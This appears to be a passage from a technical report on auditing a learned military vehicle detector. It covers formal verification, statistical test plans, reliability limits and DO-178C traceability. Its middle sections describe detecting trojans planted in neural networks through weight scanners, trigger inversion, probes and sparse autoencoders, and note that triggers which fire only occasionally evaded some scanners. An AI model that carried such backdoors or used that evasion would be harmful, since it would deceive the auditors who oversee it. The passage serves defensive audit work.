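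Verification tools now compete in a yearly contest. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the next contest, which again compared the tools' scalability and speed. The organizers run all the tools on standard hardware and use common file formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties. A program office can require delivery in ONNX so that independent evaluators can try several tools on the same model.

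The size of network a tool can verify depends on the architecture and the property as well as the number of weights, so there is no single size limit. A program should try a current tool on its own network and property before promising a proof in the specification.

The vehicle detector's main requirement is hard to state in a form a solver can use, for the same reason that no engineer could write the detector's rule by hand. Vidot and colleagues describe this difficulty for a runway detector. A solver could still check a narrower property, such as whether the detector's answer for a given image stays the same when every pixel changes by up to two brightness levels. If the proof succeeds for 870 of 1,000 test images, the auditors can certify the property for those 870 images and that weights file. Each proof covers more variations of an image than anyone could test, but it doesn't cover a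 view of the same vehicle from another angle.

The impossibility proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues are consistent with these results because they concern what an efficient program can do, and exact verification may take exponential time. When a solver finishes, its answer covers every input in the range, including any trigger there, but it may never finish on a large network.

### Scanning weights for tampering

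Auditors can also look for statistical signs of tampering without understanding the weights. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, tested this approach in TrojAI, a program that began in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held sets of clean and tampered models. Research teams received some labeled models to build their scanners, and NIST ran the scanners on models the teams had never seen.

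In many of the scanners, one program calculates simple statistics for each layer, such as the average and largest weights, and a second learns which patterns distinguish tampered models from clean ones. Reese and colleagues score the scanners by AUC, the probability that a scanner rates a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The table compares two weight-based methods with the best result from other entries in four of the rounds.

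| Task of the scanned models | Weight statistics | Linear classification of weights | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These impressive results are evidence that inspecting weights can uncover tampering. But the two weight-based methods had their worst results on object detection, the task closest to the vehicle detector's. Scanning also became less accurate as models grew, because tampering can be spread more thinly across a large network. TrojAI did not cover models with more than about seven billion weights.

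The order of the units also mattered in practice. Linear classification scored only 0.54 on one set of small image classifiers trained from random starting weights. Huster and colleagues then sorted the values within each block of weights, so that reordering the units made no difference, and the score rose to 0.87. Sorting also discards information about position, and it lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80 on one set of models that shared a starting point.

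A scanner of this kind must be trained on example models. Huster and colleagues concentrated on rounds that offered at least 40 labeled models of each architecture. For the vehicle detector, evaluators might therefore have to train dozens of clean and tampered copies before they could scan the delivered one. A shared government library of such models would reduce this work, but only for programs that use the same architectures.

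Another method, trigger inversion, searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the program, especially as models grew. Its advantage for an audit is that testers can try the recovered pattern themselves.

Both methods can raise false alarms, because a shortcut that a clean model has learned can look like a planted trigger. Suppose a scanner flags 90% of tampered models and 10% of clean ones, and that 10 of every 1,000 deliveries are tampered. It will flag nine tampered models and 99 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct. Of the 892 models it passes, one will be tampered. Passing the scan therefore cuts the chance of tampering from 1% to about 0.1%, a useful reduction that depends on the attacker using methods like those in the scanner's training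 examples.

An attacker who needs a trigger to work only occasionally may be harder to catch. In one NIST round, the triggers in all the backdoored language models worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams' scanners separated these models perfectly from clean ones. When evaluators tried the same scanners on models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst were roughly at the level of guessing. That follow-up test used only 12 models, and a similar change made little difference in the question-answering round.

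The audit record can reasonably state that a named scanner, calibrated on a listed set of models of the same architecture, found no sign of the kinds of tampering in that set. The record should also include the scanner's measured rates of missed tampering and false alarms. If the scanner finds a trojan, repairing the model and accepting it is a poor option, because Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem.

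### Interpretability as an audit tool

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model reaches its outputs, which is closer to what a PCA auditor wants from a design document. TrojAI's evaluators tried several interpretability techniques on models in which they had planted trojans, so they could check the answers.

Linear probes gave the best results. A probe uses a weighted sum of the activity inside one layer to predict whether a trojan is active. In 40 language models, each with 32 layers, the best probe for a typical trojan had an AUC of 0.993. The signal was usually present by the fourth layer. The average AUC fell to 0.865 when the planted response could appear anywhere after the trigger instead of directly after it.

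However, the evaluators trained each probe on examples with and without the trigger, so they had to know the trigger beforehand. Auditors therefore can't use this method to search for unknown faults, though it is suitable for monitoring a known one. For example, if testers have found that a certain roof pattern makes the detector miss trucks, a probe might warn the operator when that fault is active, but they would need to test the probe's accuracy on vehicle images separately.

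Sparse autoencoders should be better suited to such a search. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to re-express a layer's mixed activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, this would separate the distributed representation so that each feature has its own entry. The evaluators planted a trojan triggered by the word "playfully" in a question-answering model. To find a feature that responded to the trigger, they compared the active features in texts with the trigger, texts with the harmless word "talkative" and ordinary texts. The differences they found also appeared between harmless texts, so they could not conclude that the autoencoder had isolated the trojan. They caution that this doesn't rule out the method, because sparse autoencoders are difficult to train.

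A 2024 competition tested whether people could use what these tools recover. The organizers planted 16 trojans in one ResNet-50 classifier and kept four secret from the entrants. They showed the recovered triggers to 100 people, who had to identify each one from eight options. TrojAI evaluators entered a method that turns a recovered trigger into a more natural picture, and it had the second-highest average recognition rate.

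Its results varied widely across the 12 disclosed trojans. One trigger was a small picture of a clownfish, which made the classifier report an albatross 93.3% of the time, and 92% of participants recognized it from the recovered image. Another trojan gave the whole image the texture of elephant skin and worked every time, but only 5% recognized it, fewer than the 12.5% expected from guessing. An auditor who relied on the recovered images would have found the first trojan but probably missed the second.

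A recovered picture is most useful as a lead for further tests. Auditors who see something like a clownfish can ask the testers to paste it onto ordinary test images and count how often the output changes. The audit record should include the picture, the count and the version of the weights file.

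## Writing performance requirements that an audit can test

An FCA of the vehicle detector depends mainly on test results, and auditors can use those results to decide whether it passes only if the specification defines a pass beforehand. A requirement to "detect vehicles" doesn't define one. It could be read to pass a detector that finds only one truck in a week, or to fail one that misses a single camouflaged truck.

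The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems uses the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything to describe two opposite mistakes. One is to specify the behavior in so much detail that the requirements conflict, as when the arm "shall not contact objects" but must also grasp the tool. Replacing "objects" with a list doesn't help, because no list can include everything that might enter the workspace. The other mistake is to delete the behavior as untestable. A statistical requirement avoids both mistakes because it specifies how often the detector must succeed and lets the developers decide how to achieve that.

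### The parts of a testable requirement

A performance requirement needs to specify test conditions as well as a percentage. Suppose the specification requires the detector to find 90% of vehicles but does not mention conditions. The contractor tests it on 250 vehicles in open terrain by day and finds 240, then on 50 in woods at night and finds 31. The total is 271 of 300, or 90.3%. Government testers use 150 vehicles in each setting, get the same success rates as the contractor, and find 237 of 300, or 79%. Both calculations are correct, and the specification gives the auditors no basis for choosing between them.

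The table breaks the example detector's requirement into parts. The specific limits are invented.

| Part | Wording | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of vehicle passes in which the detector flags the vehicle | Whether to count vehicles, frames or flights |
| Threshold | At least 90% | How good is good enough |
| Confidence | 90% | How many trials the testers need |
| Operating conditions | Each of 12 combinations of terrain, light and season | Whether daylight results can make up for night results |
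| Trial | One pass over one vehicle, from 100 to 300 meters up, with at least half the vehicle visible | Whether a hidden truck counts as a miss |
| Correct answer | A box that overlaps the marked vehicle by at least 0.5, within three seconds of its entering view | Whether a late or misplaced box counts |
| False alarms | No more than one per 10 flight hours, with 90% confidence | Whether a detector can pass by flagging everything |

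The operating conditions need measurable boundaries. "Night" could mean that the sun is more than six degrees below the horizon, and "wooded" that trees cover more than 40% of the ground within 50 meters of the vehicle. Otherwise, if the system misses a vehicle at dusk, the contractor can argue that it was neither day nor night. The definitions should also cover the state of the sensor, such as a wet or dirty lens. Within each condition, testers need to choose cases that represent expected use, because a system that detects 90% of large trucks on roads may detect a smaller share of all vehicles.

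Engineers usually measure the overlap between two boxes as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and one is offset 10 pixels to the side of the other, they share 600 pixels and cover 1,000, so the overlap is 0.6. If the offset is 20 pixels, the overlap falls to 0.33 and the detection counts as a miss.

Word order can also change what a requirement means. In *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) added probabilities to FRET, a NASA tool that turns requirements in restricted English into formal logic. They decided against putting the probability at the start of the sentence, where it would apply to the whole statement. A detector that never flags anything could pass the requirement "with probability of at least 0.9, if a vehicle is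 in view, the detector flags it". If vehicles appear in only 5% of frames, the if-then statement is automatically true in the other 95%. The safer wording is "if a vehicle is in view, then with probability of at least 0.9 the detector flags it".

### How many trials the testers need

The simplest test plan allows no misses. To find its size, assume that the detector's true success rate is exactly the threshold p and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then pⁿ. For a test with confidence C, a detector at the threshold should pass with a probability of no more than 1 − C:

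pⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the smallest number of trials:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(p), rounded up

To show 90% performance with 90% confidence, a detector must complete 22 trials without a miss, because ln(0.1)/ln(0.9) = 21.9. A detector whose true detection rate is 90% would do this 9.8% of the time, and a worse detector would do so less often.

| Required performance | Confidence | Trials with no misses | Total for 12 conditions |
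|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 | 264 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 | 708 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 | 3,588 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 | 35,940 |

At 95% confidence, the number of trials required is roughly three divided by the permitted miss rate. Each extra nine in the requirement, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, therefore makes the test about 10 times larger.

For false alarms, the testers count flight hours instead of trials. If false alarms occur at a constant average rate, the number of hours they must fly without one to show that the system meets the requirement is −ln(1 − C) divided by the permitted rate, where C is the confidence level. For a permitted rate of one false alarm per 10 hours and 90% confidence, that is 2.303 × 10, or about 23 hours.

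A plan can also allow some misses if it includes more trials. The testers add the probabilities of zero misses, one miss and so on up to the permitted number, and choose the smallest n for which the total is at most 1 − C. With 38 trials and a true success rate of 90%, the chance of no misses is 0.9³⁸ = 0.018, and the chance of exactly one is 38 × 0.1 × 0.9³⁷ = 0.077. The total is 0.095, below the limit of 0.10, so 38 trials with at most one miss also demonstrate 90% performance with 90% confidence. Allowing two misses requires 52 trials.

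### The developer's risk

Small tests protect the government but often reject good detectors. A detector that truly finds 95% of vehicles has only a 32% chance (0.95²²) of passing a test that allows no misses in 22 trials. Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good product the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. All four plans in the table keep the consumer's risk below 10%, but the producer's risk varies greatly.

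| Trials | Misses allowed | Chance that a 90% detector passes | Chance that a 95% detector passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 9.8% | 32% |
| 38 | 1 | 9.5% | 43% |
| 52 | 2 | 9.7% | 51% |
| 200 | 14 | 9.3% | 92% |

The risk is much greater when the detector has to pass in each of 12 conditions. A detector that is 95% accurate in every condition has about a one in 760,000 chance of passing 12 separate 22-trial tests. It would need a true accuracy of 99.96% to have a 90% chance. A contractor who understands this will either charge for a far better detector than the government asked for or dispute the result. With 200 trials per condition, or 2,400 in total, the 95% detector passes all 12 tests about 38% of the time.

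The government's protection doesn't weaken in the same way. A detector that falls short in only one condition still has to pass the test for that condition, so its overall chance of acceptance remains below 10%. The testers therefore don't need to raise the confidence level to account for running 12 tests.

A program office can deal with both risks by specifying two figures: the performance it wants to reject, such as 90%, and the performance that should usually pass, such as 95%. Such a pair would fit in the master plan for an Air Force test program, which already contains "thresholds and objectives", according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). In defense acquisition, these are the minimum acceptable value and the desired one. The threshold should also be in the specification, because the FCA checks the item against it. The contract also has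 to fix the test plan in advance, because a contractor who can repeat a failed test or submit the best of several candidates is more likely to pass than these figures suggest.

### Why frames are not independent trials

A single flight can produce thousands of frames, but testers can't count each one as a trial. Neighboring frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a truck in one will probably miss it in the next.

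Correlation measures this dependence from 0, where the results are unrelated, to 1, where every frame in a group gives the same result. If a detector misses 10% of frames overall and the correlation within a group is 0.5, then after one miss the chance of missing another frame in that group is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%.

To find out how much the frames are worth, start with the variance, which measures how far a result tends to vary by chance. In a group of m frames, each frame contributes its own variance, and every pair of correlated frames contributes more. With correlation ρ, the group's total has 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance that independent frames would give. Dividing the number of frames by this factor gives the effective number of trials:

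effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 2,000 frames in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the frames provide about as much information as 190 independent trials.

This can reverse an audit's result. If the detector finds the vehicle in 1,830 of the 2,000 frames, its score is 91.5%. Treating the frames as independent gives a lower bound of 90.7% at 90% confidence (using the normal approximation), so the detector passes. With 190 effective trials, the bound is 88.9%, so the test has not shown that the detector meets the requirement. A faster camera wouldn't help much, because doubling the frames in each group to 40 raises the effective number only from 190 to 195.

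The simplest remedy is to count one pass over one vehicle as one trial, as the example requirement does. But 22 passes over the same parked truck still test only one truck in one place, so the requirement should also set a minimum number of different vehicles, sites and days.

If the testers want to use all the frames, they can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole flights. They draw flights at random from the test, allowing repeats, keep every frame from each chosen flight and recalculate the score. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the scores shows how uncertain the result is. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, resamples its 76 source tasks 5,000 times in the same way, to preserve the dependence among cases from the same task. The method is unreliable with only three or four flights, however many frames they contain.

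### Numerical requirements in aviation research

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives numerical performance requirements for the learned component of a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" runway sign. The requirements are a research example, not an adopted standard, but Pai connects the performance required on each image to a safety objective for the aircraft.

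The safety assessment classifies a failure of the warning as minor, which allows a probability of up to one in 1,000 per flight hour. The analysis then divides this allowance among the possible causes, which leaves the learned component a limit of two missed signs in every 10,000 taxi operations. The component must therefore detect the sign with a probability of at least 0.9998.

The detector can be less accurate than that on each image because it examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if at least six contain a detection. Pai sets the permitted miss rate per image at 0.1. If misses were independent across images, the chance of seven or more in 12 would be about one in 20,000, well below the allowed one in 5,000.

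But successive images of the same sign are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. He argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirements but not for verifying them. If a detector saw a given sign either in every image or in none, a 10% miss rate per image would mean missing 10% of signs, which is 500 times the allowance. An auditor therefore can't accept single-image results as proof that the detector meets the requirement for a whole taxi operation. Showing 0.9998 directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss.

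Pai also calculates that 26,393 independent samples are enough to keep measured error within 0.012 of true error with at least 99.9% probability. The calculation holds for any distribution of data, so it gives a pessimistic figure. Other methods can require fewer samples if their assumptions hold.

Mavridou and colleagues tested their tool partly on requirements from the aerospace company RTX for automated taxiing, takeoff and landing. One requires that, in automatic takeoff mode, the component that selects sensors detect any incursion at the next time step with a probability above 99%. The tool's format has fields for the component, the condition, the probability and the timing, but none for a confidence level. An engineer has to add the confidence level and define a trial before testers can work out the size of the test.

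### The limit for rare, severe failures

These methods are practical when a requirement allows one miss in 10 or in 100, but not when failures must almost never happen because they could kill people, as when a detector chooses landing sites for an aircraft carrying passengers.

Two papers from 1993 established the problem for conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a 10-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. A test that distinguished this system from one 10 times worse, while keeping both the producer's and the consumer's risk low, would take 342 years.

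Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much an observer with no earlier knowledge of a program should infer from a period without failures. Under their assumptions, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for t more hours without failure. After 1,000 such hours, the probability is 50% for another 1,000 hours and 10% for another 9,000.

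Littlewood and Strigini also examined other evidence that might fill the gap. If a company's method has succeeded on all n of its earlier products, and nothing else is known about the method, the expected chance of success on the next product is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give 90%, far short of near certainty. Formal proofs apply to a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence, but they concluded that the improvement would not be dramatic.

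Adding a second detector helps less if both detectors tend to miss the same obstacles. If two detectors each miss 1% of obstacles and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 cases. But a snow-covered boulder at dusk is likely to be hard for both to detect. If the second detector misses half of the obstacles that the first one misses, the pair misses one in 200. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

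### Replies to the limit

Littlewood and Strigini later reassessed their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They kept their basic conclusion but rejected the fixed limits that other writers had attributed to them, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000. The level of reliability that testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. Faster computers had made very large simulated tests practical by then, but the doubt shifted to whether the test equipment and the means of judging each answer could be trusted.

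Testers often judge a learned detector's answers against labels made by people. If two in every 1,000 labels are wrong, a test can't confirm a miss rate of one in 10,000, however many images it contains. If the test images are simulated, the detector also may not perform equally well on real ones.

Simulation is most useful for systems that act only occasionally. According to Butler and Finelli, a system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need about 1.3 years of testing for the same one-in-a-billion target. A flight control system that receives 10 or more inputs a second would need over a million years. A system that chooses a landing site once per flight is closer to the first case, so simulation is more useful for testing it, if the simulation is realistic.

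Other researchers combine test results with earlier evidence through conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the prior beliefs they can justify, then calculate the least favorable conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes using this method with staged deployment, in which a small fleet limits the early risk while its safe operation provides evidence for deploying a larger one. A military program could similarly start with a few aircraft on a test range.

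The method can support a claim that software is free of faults. That claim may be plausible for a short conventional program, but not for a vehicle detector that is expected to miss some trucks. Assessors of a detector therefore have to rely on estimates of its failure rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) cautions that this rate may not stay constant after a software update or in a changed environment.

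Dependence between tests is also a problem for Bayesian methods. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that when an assessor starts with weak evidence, a long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence in the required bound. One reason is that strongly dependent tests could also produce an unbroken run from an unreliable system. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports a more favorable result, giving conservative bounds that allow for doubt about independence and still come close to the usual result. The practical lesson from both papers is to collect evidence about dependence before a long test, for example by checking whether misses cluster by flight.

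Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect reject all numerical reliability claims for software as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. The concern has some basis, since Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses claiming accidents are sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong". But a program that doesn't use numbers still has to decide whether its other safeguards are adequate, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is the natural way to debate that question.

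A program office can often avoid an untestable figure by changing the design. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop questions whether the software itself needs such extreme reliability. If a laser rangefinder checks every landing site that the detector proposes, the program might require the detector to avoid unsafe sites only 99.9% of the time. A test of 2,995 independent trials without a failure can demonstrate that with 95% confidence. The safety analysis must then show how often the rangefinder catches the detector's mistakes, based on tests at the sites the detector got wrong, because those sites may be difficult for the rangefinder too.

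## Tracing requirements to data, training runs and tests

Auditors need a well-written requirement to know what counts as a pass, and they need trace links from that requirement to whatever implements and verifies it. The most detailed rules on such links come from civil aviation. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, cites DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, which both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept as a means of compliance. A military contract can adopt the same standard, so anyone using it there needs to know which parts a trained model can satisfy.

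### What two-way tracing proves

Under DO-178C, developers write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from. They then create two-way links between both kinds of requirement, the source code and the tests. The number of objectives they must meet depends on the software's level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety.

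Downward tracing checks that every requirement has code, and upward tracing checks that every piece of code has a requirement. Suppose a reviewer of the battery-warning program finds two lines that silence the alarm whenever a maintenance flag is set. No requirement covers a maintenance flag, so the lines are orphans. Either someone forgot to write the requirement, or the aircraft has a function nobody asked for, which could suppress the warning of an empty battery.

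Reviewers can overlook two lines of code, so DO-178C adds a measurement called structural coverage. Testers run the tests they derived from the requirements, and a tool records which parts of the code ran. If the battery program has 40 statements and the tests run 38 of them, the other two need an explanation. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) explains that such gaps can indicate unintended functions in the code, or shortcomings in the requirements or the tests. For more critical software, testers also check that each decision in the code has gone both ways, and that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome.

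### What training takes away

Engineers can trace a requirement down only to a trained model's weights as a whole. They can't trace a particular weight back up, because nobody can identify the requirement it serves. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a machine-learned model can't meet DO-178C's traceability objectives.

Structural coverage can't make up for this, because a network sends every image through the same arithmetic. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input ran all of a network's code. The same can happen with the small network described earlier, with its hidden third unit, −100·max(0, x − 50). Programmers usually write the max step once and reuse it for every unit. At x = 2, the first two units are on and the third is off, so this single test runs every statement and covers both outcomes of the max step's decision. The coverage report shows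 100%, even though the network still outputs −699 instead of 301 at x = 60.

Losing upward tracing matters more than weakening downward tracing because requirement-based tests can partly replace only downward tracing. If the detector can't find trucks at night, a night-time test will reveal it. But the detector might also stop flagging vehicles whenever an orange tarpaulin is in view. No requirement mentions tarpaulins, so testers have no reason to include one. If one vehicle pass in 5,000 includes a tarpaulin, there is about a 4% chance that one will appear in a test of 200 passes. Even if one did, the resulting miss would probably fall within the number the test plan allows, and nobody would investigate it.

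Researchers have proposed new coverage measures, such as counting how many of a network's units switch on during testing. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel considered these measures in a later paper, *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, but said they need further analysis before anyone can match them to DO-178C's levels.

### A substitute chain of records

A program can still link the requirement to the delivered model through a chain of seven development records: the system requirement, the model requirement, the data requirement, the dataset version, the training run, the model file and the test result.

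The model requirement restates the system requirement in terms of the model's input. Dmitriev and colleagues did this for an invented system that reads airport signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. The system had to recognize signs less than 75 meters away. The network received only pixels, so it had to recognize signs between 10 and 30 pixels high.

An auditor can check such a conversion with geometry. Suppose the vehicle detector's camera looks straight down from 300 meters, has a 40-degree field of view and records images 1,920 pixels wide. Each image covers 218 meters of ground, so a five-meter car is about 44 pixels long, and a model requirement to find vehicles at least 40 pixels long covers the system requirement. If the program switches to a 60-degree lens, the same car is only 28 pixels long. An auditor who follows the trace link will then find that the model requirement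 no longer covers the system requirement.

The data requirement specifies which images the developers must collect. For a more critical version of the sign reader, *Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, lists the airports, weather, times of day, distances, camera heights and sideways offsets that the datasets had to include. The times of day were morning, afternoon, dusk and dawn, but not night. An auditor could find that gap by reading the list, before anyone trained a network.

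The team linked the data requirements to the datasets by tagging each image with the requirements it met. The DataTrace tool collected the tags into a matrix and charted how many images covered each requirement. Two-way tracing works well at this step and can reveal both data requirements without images (childless parents) and images without a matching requirement (orphans). For example, the team generated its earlier images at four airports, but the later data requirements name only three. Any images from the fourth, Anchorage, that remained in the reused dataset would show up as orphans.

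Counting the images for each tag separately can still miss gaps. The listed values allow 1,296 combinations of airport, weather, time, distance, height and offset, but the reused dataset had 500 simulated images. Every tag could therefore have plenty of images while most combinations, such as fog at dusk in Boston, had none. For the vehicle detector, the auditor should ask for counts for each of the 12 operating conditions, because the requirement applies to each one.

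The dataset also needs a version number, because developers add, remove and relabel images. Ordinary version-control software handles large image collections poorly, so Dmitriev and colleagues used DVC, an open-source tool that stores the images on a server and keeps a small text reference to them under version control. The training log records the dataset version, the program version, the settings, the random seed and the resulting model file. The test report identifies that file and the requirement tested. The team linked tests to requirements by sorting the test images into folders named after the requirements.

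### A trace table for winter nights

The table follows the detector's requirement for wooded terrain on winter nights through the chain. All the entries are invented.

| From | To | What the auditor can establish | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| System requirement S-14: find 90% of vehicles, with 90% confidence | Model requirement M-14: find vehicles at least 40 pixels long in night images | The camera geometry supports the conversion | Reasoning |
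| M-14 | Data requirement D-31: at least 4,000 training images of wooded terrain on winter nights | The conditions match, but no calculation yields 4,000 | Judgment |
| D-31 | Dataset version 7: 4,180 matching images | The tags are correct in a sample, and the count is right | Count |
| Dataset version 7 | Training run 112 | The run used this dataset | **History only** |
| Training run 112 | Model file 3.2 | The run produced this file | **History only** |
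| Model file 3.2 | Test result: 189 of 200 vehicles found | The file meets the requirement under the 200-trial plan | Measurement |

The two links marked "history only" can be accurate without showing why the detector works at night. They establish that 4,180 images went into the run that produced the file. The detector may have learned to find vehicles at night from those images, or mostly from images of built-up areas at night. The log would look the same even if a fault in the loading program had turned the winter-night images black.

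In conventional software, the link from a requirement to code shows how the software produces the required behavior, because an engineer can read the formula and calculate the warning threshold. For the detector, an engineer cannot reason this way past the training run. Evidence about its behavior therefore comes from the test result, which would be just as valid if the developers had lost every earlier record.

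Records of past datasets and training runs are still worth keeping, because without them a team would have to guess why a retrained model got worse. If a detector's score on winter nights fell from 94% to 85% after retraining, an engineer comparing the records might find that dataset version 8 has 1,900 fewer winter-night images because someone misspelled a tag. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the purposes of EASA's guidance on data traceability include finding the causes of anomalies and confirming that a delivered model matches a known dataset and training setup.

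A program that needs evidence of cause can run an experiment. The developers train five detectors with the winter-night images and five without them, changing the seed each time. If the first group finds an average of 94% of vehicles on winter nights and the second finds 71%, the images clearly help. This result applies to the training recipe, and so only indirectly to file 3.2, but it is much stronger evidence than a log entry. The experiment takes 10 training runs and tests only one group of images.

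### Tracing an output back to training examples

Influence functions are an attempt to answer such questions without retraining. They estimate how a model's weights, and therefore its outputs, would change if the developers removed one training example. If they were reliable, an auditor could use them to identify which training images caused a model to miss a truck.

The method starts from weights θ that minimize the average loss over n training examples. At that minimum, the examples' pulls on the weights cancel out. Removing example z takes away its pull, and the weights move until the others balance again. The estimated movement is

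change in θ ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ · g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient, the direction in which a small change in the weights raises the loss on z fastest. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss curves around the minimum. Where it curves sharply, the weights move only a little.

For example, a model with one weight, θ, might predict θ as the length of every vehicle, with a loss of ½(θ − z)² on a vehicle of length z. Trained on lengths of 4, 5 and 9 meters, it settles on their average, θ = 6. For the nine-meter vehicle, the gradient is 6 − 9 = −3 and the curvature is 1, so the estimated change in θ from removing that vehicle is −3/3 = −1 meter. The actual change is −1.5 meters, because the other two lengths average 4.5. The estimate improves with more data and would be off by only 0.1% with 1,000 examples.

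*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this method from statistics to modern machine learning and showed that it could help people find mislabeled training examples. But the formula assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither assumption normally holds for a deep network. Engineers also have to approximate the Hessian because it is too large to compute directly. For a detector with five million weights, it has 25 trillion entries.

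Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that influence-function estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Accuracy also depended on the training settings and on which test example the researchers chose. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the estimates often approximate how the existing model would change if someone adjusted it to do worse on one example while keeping its other predictions close to what they were. That can be useful for debugging, but it doesn't predict the result of retraining without the example.

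Checking the estimates is difficult too, because retraining is noisy. Suppose removing one image changes the detector's confidence in a particular truck by 0.001, while changing the random seed typically shifts it by 0.05. To measure the image's effect to within about half its size, the developers would need roughly 20,000 training runs with the image and 20,000 without it. Removing thousands of images at once has a much larger effect, so five runs of each kind might be enough in the winter-night experiment.

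Newer methods reduce the noise by combining several trained models. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) reported in *TRAK* that their method needed only a handful of models to match the accuracy of methods that train thousands. The combined result describes what the training recipe tends to produce, so it may not hold for the single model file an auditor has to judge.

An auditor should use an influence score as a lead, not accept it as a trace link. If the scores connect a missed truck to 30 training images and a reviewer finds that 12 of them have wrong labels, those labels are a defect whether or not they caused the miss.

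### How the lowest criticality level avoids the problem

Another way to deal with the missing trace is to check when the standard requires it. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel checked the objectives for Level D, the lowest level at which a software failure affects safety.

They proposed that the developers train the network as part of system design and hand the finished network to the software team. The software team treats it as a set of low-level requirements, because its simple arithmetic is detailed enough to code from. At Levels A to C, those requirements would have to trace to high-level requirements, which is impossible for weights. At Level D, the objectives for low-level requirements don't apply. The team can meet the remaining objectives, such as writing high-level requirements and testing against them, by conventional means.

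This argument depends on how the weights are classified. A weights file also seems to fit DO-178C's category for data files that change a program's behavior, such as configuration tables. But developers who use that category must verify all the behavior that results from the file's contents, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network.

The team used the airport-sign reader as its demonstration. The Level D version reads signs aloud to a pilot, who can still see them and remains in control. The team generated about 1,000 images with a flight simulator, kept 500, and used 55% of them for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing. It also labeled about 50 frames from real cockpit videos. The network found more than 99% of the signs in the combined test images, exceeding the 95% requirement.

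An FCA auditor would have several objections to this result as acceptance evidence:

- The team examined failures on the test images and retrained the network until it passed, so these images were not an independent test set.
- The real frames were too few. Even 50 correct answers out of 50 would fall short of the 59 trials needed to show 95% performance with 95% confidence.
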